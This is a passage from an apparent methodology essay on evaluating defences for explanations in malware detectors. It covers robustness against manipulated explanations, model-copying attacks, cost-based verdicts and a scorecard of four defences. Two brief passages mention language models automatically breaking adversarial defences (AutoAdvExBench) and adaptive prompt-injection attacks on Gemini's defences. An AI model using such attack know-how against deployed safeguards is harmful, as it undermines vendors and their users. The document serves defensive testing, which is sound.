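Robustness also varies from file to file. Most files may be far from any boundary where the explanation flips, but an attacker needs only one file near such a boundary. A test should report the share of files whose explanation an attack can change by more than a stated limit, and the largest change it found.

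A defense's performance can also vary between trained copies of the same model. In the study by Hahnemann and colleagues, CRC's fooling rate averaged 38% over three separately trained copies, with a standard deviation of 22 points. A vendor ships one copy, so the test has to be run on that copy.

### Leakage beyond what the attacker could get anyway

Measured marginal leakage can mislead if the attack performs poorly without explanations, so the tester should also run the best attack that ignores explanations against the service that provides them.

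Magara and colleagues show how misleading a test can be without that second comparison. Against the published attack alone, Autolycus, hiding LIME's bin edges looked more effective as the attacker's query budget grew. For a decision tree on the crop data, the loss in surrogate agreement grew from 19.9 points at the smallest budget to 38.0 at the largest. An attacker who computed his own edges lost no agreement.

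The original study of Autolycus trained up to 20 copies per attack and reported the one closest to the target, chosen using the same data that produced the final score. A real attacker would need more queries to choose that way. Magara and colleagues instead report the average across copies and repeat their main tests over ten separate splits of the data. On their smallest dataset, with 85 test records, one extra disagreement lowers agreement by 1.18 percentage points, so small differences there mean little.

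Agreement at a single query budget can also give the wrong answer. The attack that never requests explanations sometimes trailed the published one at 100 queries, but it had caught up by 250 in the examples Oksuz and colleagues plotted. They therefore ask for the whole curve of agreement against queries. They also give a case that shows why the number of queries matters as much as the final score. On CIFAR-10, MEGEX, an attack that uses gradients, produced a copy with 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a comparable attack without gradients needed 20 million. After 20 million queries, MEGEX's copy reached 92%. Final accuracy alone would show a gap of about ten points, but the eightfold difference in queries matters more to a vendor that limits them.

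Finally, testing a copy only on ordinary files can make it look better than it is. A tree may contain branches that no ordinary file reaches, and a copy that misses them still scores well. Those branches matter to a malware author searching for a gap in the detector. When someone claims to have recovered the full model, Oksuz and colleagues prefer to also test it on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values.

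### Files that run, and testers with no stake

Most attacks on record change features one at a time and independently, but a program's features are linked. Adding a function raises the import count, and compressing the file changes hundreds of features at once. Rajhans and Khawarev's altered traffic records included connections that no network could produce.

Unrealistic attacks can overstate the danger when the changes are impossible, and understate it when a real edit goes beyond the limit the tester chose. A tester can sensibly begin with an attacker who can change features freely within generous limits. If the explainer withstands this attacker, and every practical edit falls within those limits, the tester can stop. If it fails, the tester still has to produce altered malware that runs and does its job, or altered traffic that a network would carry. Copying attacks need the same check,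 because a detector that accepts only files can't be queried with feature values that don't come from a file.

Finally, people who didn't design the defence must retest it. They need its code, the trained model or a faithful test version, and the vendor's stated claim. Tramèr and colleagues could do their retests partly because every team whose defence they examined had released its code or supplied it on request. A commercial vendor will hesitate to hand over its detector, but it can give testers access under contract.

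Retesting may also become easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples without human help. A vendor could run such a model against its explainer before release and might find a flaw before malware authors do. If the model finds none, the vendor has learned only that one more attack failed.

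### Three verdicts

Each verdict on a defence should apply to a specific claim and state the data and limits of that claim, because the same defence can meet one demand and fail another.

**Proved within limits** means a certificate covers the claim. The verdict has to state the limits, such as how many features may change, and whether real attackers stay within them.

**Raises the attacker's cost by a measured factor** means that the best known attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, fails within the stated budget. The factor is

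cost of success with the defence ÷ cost of the same success without it

where cost can mean queries, prepared files or computing time, as long as both halves use the same unit. If a share p of an attacker's prepared inputs succeed, he needs 1/p of them on average.

**Broken** means that an attack succeeds within the stated budget.

Whether a defense holds can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In attacks that kept the classifier's verdict unchanged and aimed for a chosen heat map, Hahnemann and colleagues fooled 30.8% of explanations on models hardened with ATEX and 0.3% on models hardened with TRADES. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker needs about 3 images on average against ATEX and about 330 against TRADES. With ten images, he gets at least one past ATEX 97% of the time and past TRADES 3% of the time. With a thousand, his chance against TRADES is 95%.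 A malware author who can generate variants automatically may have closer to a thousand attempts than ten.

### A scorecard for four defences

The table applies the nine requirements to ATEX, TRADES, hiding LIME's bin edges, and multiplicative smoothing, a certification method by Xue and colleagues that randomly blanks out features. The evidence on ATEX and TRADES comes from small photographs explained with Grad-CAM. The evidence on hiding bin edges comes from generic tabular data, and the evidence on smoothing comes from photographs and text.

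| Requirement | ATEX | TRADES | Hidden LIME edges | Multiplicative smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks adapted to the defence, run until they converge | Yes | Partly: well tuned, but not designed for it by hand | Yes | The proof replaces them within its limits |
| Several goals | Five | Five | Copying only | One |
| All three demands at one setting | No | No | No | No |
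| Baselines | No constant explanation | No constant explanation | No constant explanation | Unsmoothed model |
| Worst cases | Averages | Averages | Averages | A bound for each input |
| Best attacker without explanations | Untested | Untested | Yes | Untested |
| Real files or traffic | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Retest by outsiders | Yes | Yes | Untested | Anyone can check the proof |

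The row for real files is empty, so there is no verdict on any of the four for malware detection. The verdicts below apply to their own data and to an attacker who can prepare ten inputs or send as many queries as the experiments allowed.

| Defence | Fidelity | Robustness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATEX | Untested (drift only) | Broken | Untested |
| TRADES | Untested (drift only) | Raises cost about 330 times for a chosen heat map | Untested for explanations |
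| Hidden LIME edges | Untested | Untested | Broken for continuous features |
| Multiplicative smoothing | Proved within limits: the selected features suffice when a few others appear | Untested for altered values | Untested |

Eight of the twelve cells have no verdict. TRADES has the best record on robustness, but in Li and colleagues' experiments it about doubled the share of CIFAR-10 training images that an attacker could identify, even without explanations. That is a reason to fill in its leakage cell before anyone adopts it.

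For LIME's edges, "broken" means that hiding them doesn't stop an attacker from copying the classifier, not that showing them does harm.

### No list of attacks proves safety

Surviving every attack on a list doesn't prove that a defence holds, because the next attack may break it. This is why "proved" and "raises the cost" are separate verdicts. A failed attack can still be evidence that the defence holds, depending on how often the same test would have caught a bad defence.

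Suppose one new defence in five is strong, and strong ones always pass. If the designers' own test also passes nine weak defences in ten, a pass raises the chance that a defence is strong from 20% to 22%. If an outside team's test passes only one weak defence in ten, a pass raises it to 71%. So a tester should estimate how often the test catches weak defences by including some that are known to fail. The trial on an undefended model is the simplest version of this. If a team can't break ATEX or hidden LIME edges, its failure to break a new defence is little evidence that the defence is strong.

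This kind of evidence also goes out of date. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but five years later there was a benchmark for language models that try to do so. A verdict based on failed attacks should include its date and the resources used in the attacks, and a vendor should renew it when attacks improve or need fewer resources.

### The bar may be too high for useful partial defences

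Another objection is that the standard would discourage modest measures that help. A limit on queries won't stop a patient attacker with several licences, but it may stop most other attackers. The middle verdict is meant for such measures. To receive it, the vendor need only state how much the measure helps, against whom, and for how long.

Some risks may not justify the effort. Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown* reports on a study by Josep Domingo-Ferrer, who finds that trained models threaten the privacy of their training data less than current discussions suggest. A vendor that agrees can still follow the standard with little effort by running the best available attack on the undefended product. If the attack recovers nothing, there is no leak to defend against and no defense to test. A vendor that skips this step and adds a defense may credit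 it with stopping an attack that would have failed anyway.

Testing a defense takes less computing time than it may appear. The study by Hahnemann and colleagues used about 16,320 GPU hours, but it covered 435 trained models, or about 38 hours each, including training. A vendor with one model and five attack goals might need a few hundred hours. This estimate is based on a tiny network and small images, and it leaves out the harder work of turning attacks on features into working malware.

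A partial test is also better than none, provided the report marks which properties were not tested. Buyers can use the scorecard's untested cells to decide what to ask about. A vendor that has tested only robustness can say so, and nobody needs to treat its explainer as having failed on leakage.

### Secrecy may be worth something

Vendors can object that the standard assumes too much, since real attackers often don't know how the explainer works. That ignorance can help the vendor, as it did on file A, where the attacker who knew about the smoothing and rounding could change the displayed explanation and the attacker who didn't know about them failed.

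The vendor could measure this benefit by running an informed attack and an uninformed one and reporting both results. But the result of the informed attack should decide whether the defence holds, because the vendor can't tell when the secret has got out. The groups that buy security products under false names can study a console for as long as the licence lasts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an evaluation of defences for Google's language model, uses attacks that take those defences into account, to avoid relying on obscurity.

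Secrecy creates a further problem for explanations that it doesn't create for ordinary defences. An analyst can't interpret a SHAP value without knowing the background files, or a smoothed gradient without knowing the size of the neighbourhood it describes. A vendor that hides these settings to slow attackers also makes it harder for honest readers to judge the explanation's fidelity, and the settings most worth hiding will often be the ones those readers need.

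A vendor can publish its explanation method, including the spread of the noise, and keep narrower details secret, such as the random numbers drawn for a particular explanation. Hahnemann and colleagues mention a version in which the defender picks an explanation method at random from the more than 150 that exist, so an attacker has to prepare for many. This would probably make manipulation harder, but it would also confuse analysts, who might get a different kind of answer each time they opened an alert. It could also give someone patiently trying to copy the classifier several views of the same file.

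Defences that respond to attacks are a more promising way to keep an advantage after disclosure. *The Adaptive Arms Race* tested defences that protect image classifiers by looking for suspiciously similar queries. Its adaptive attack outperformed the other attacks against every defence except one that also adapted, against which it had very limited success. A comparable defence for an explainer might show less detail to an account that submits hundreds of near-identical files. Testers would have to attack this rule too, including by spreading queries over several accounts. They would also have to check how often it withholds detail from honest analysts studying variants of one malware family.
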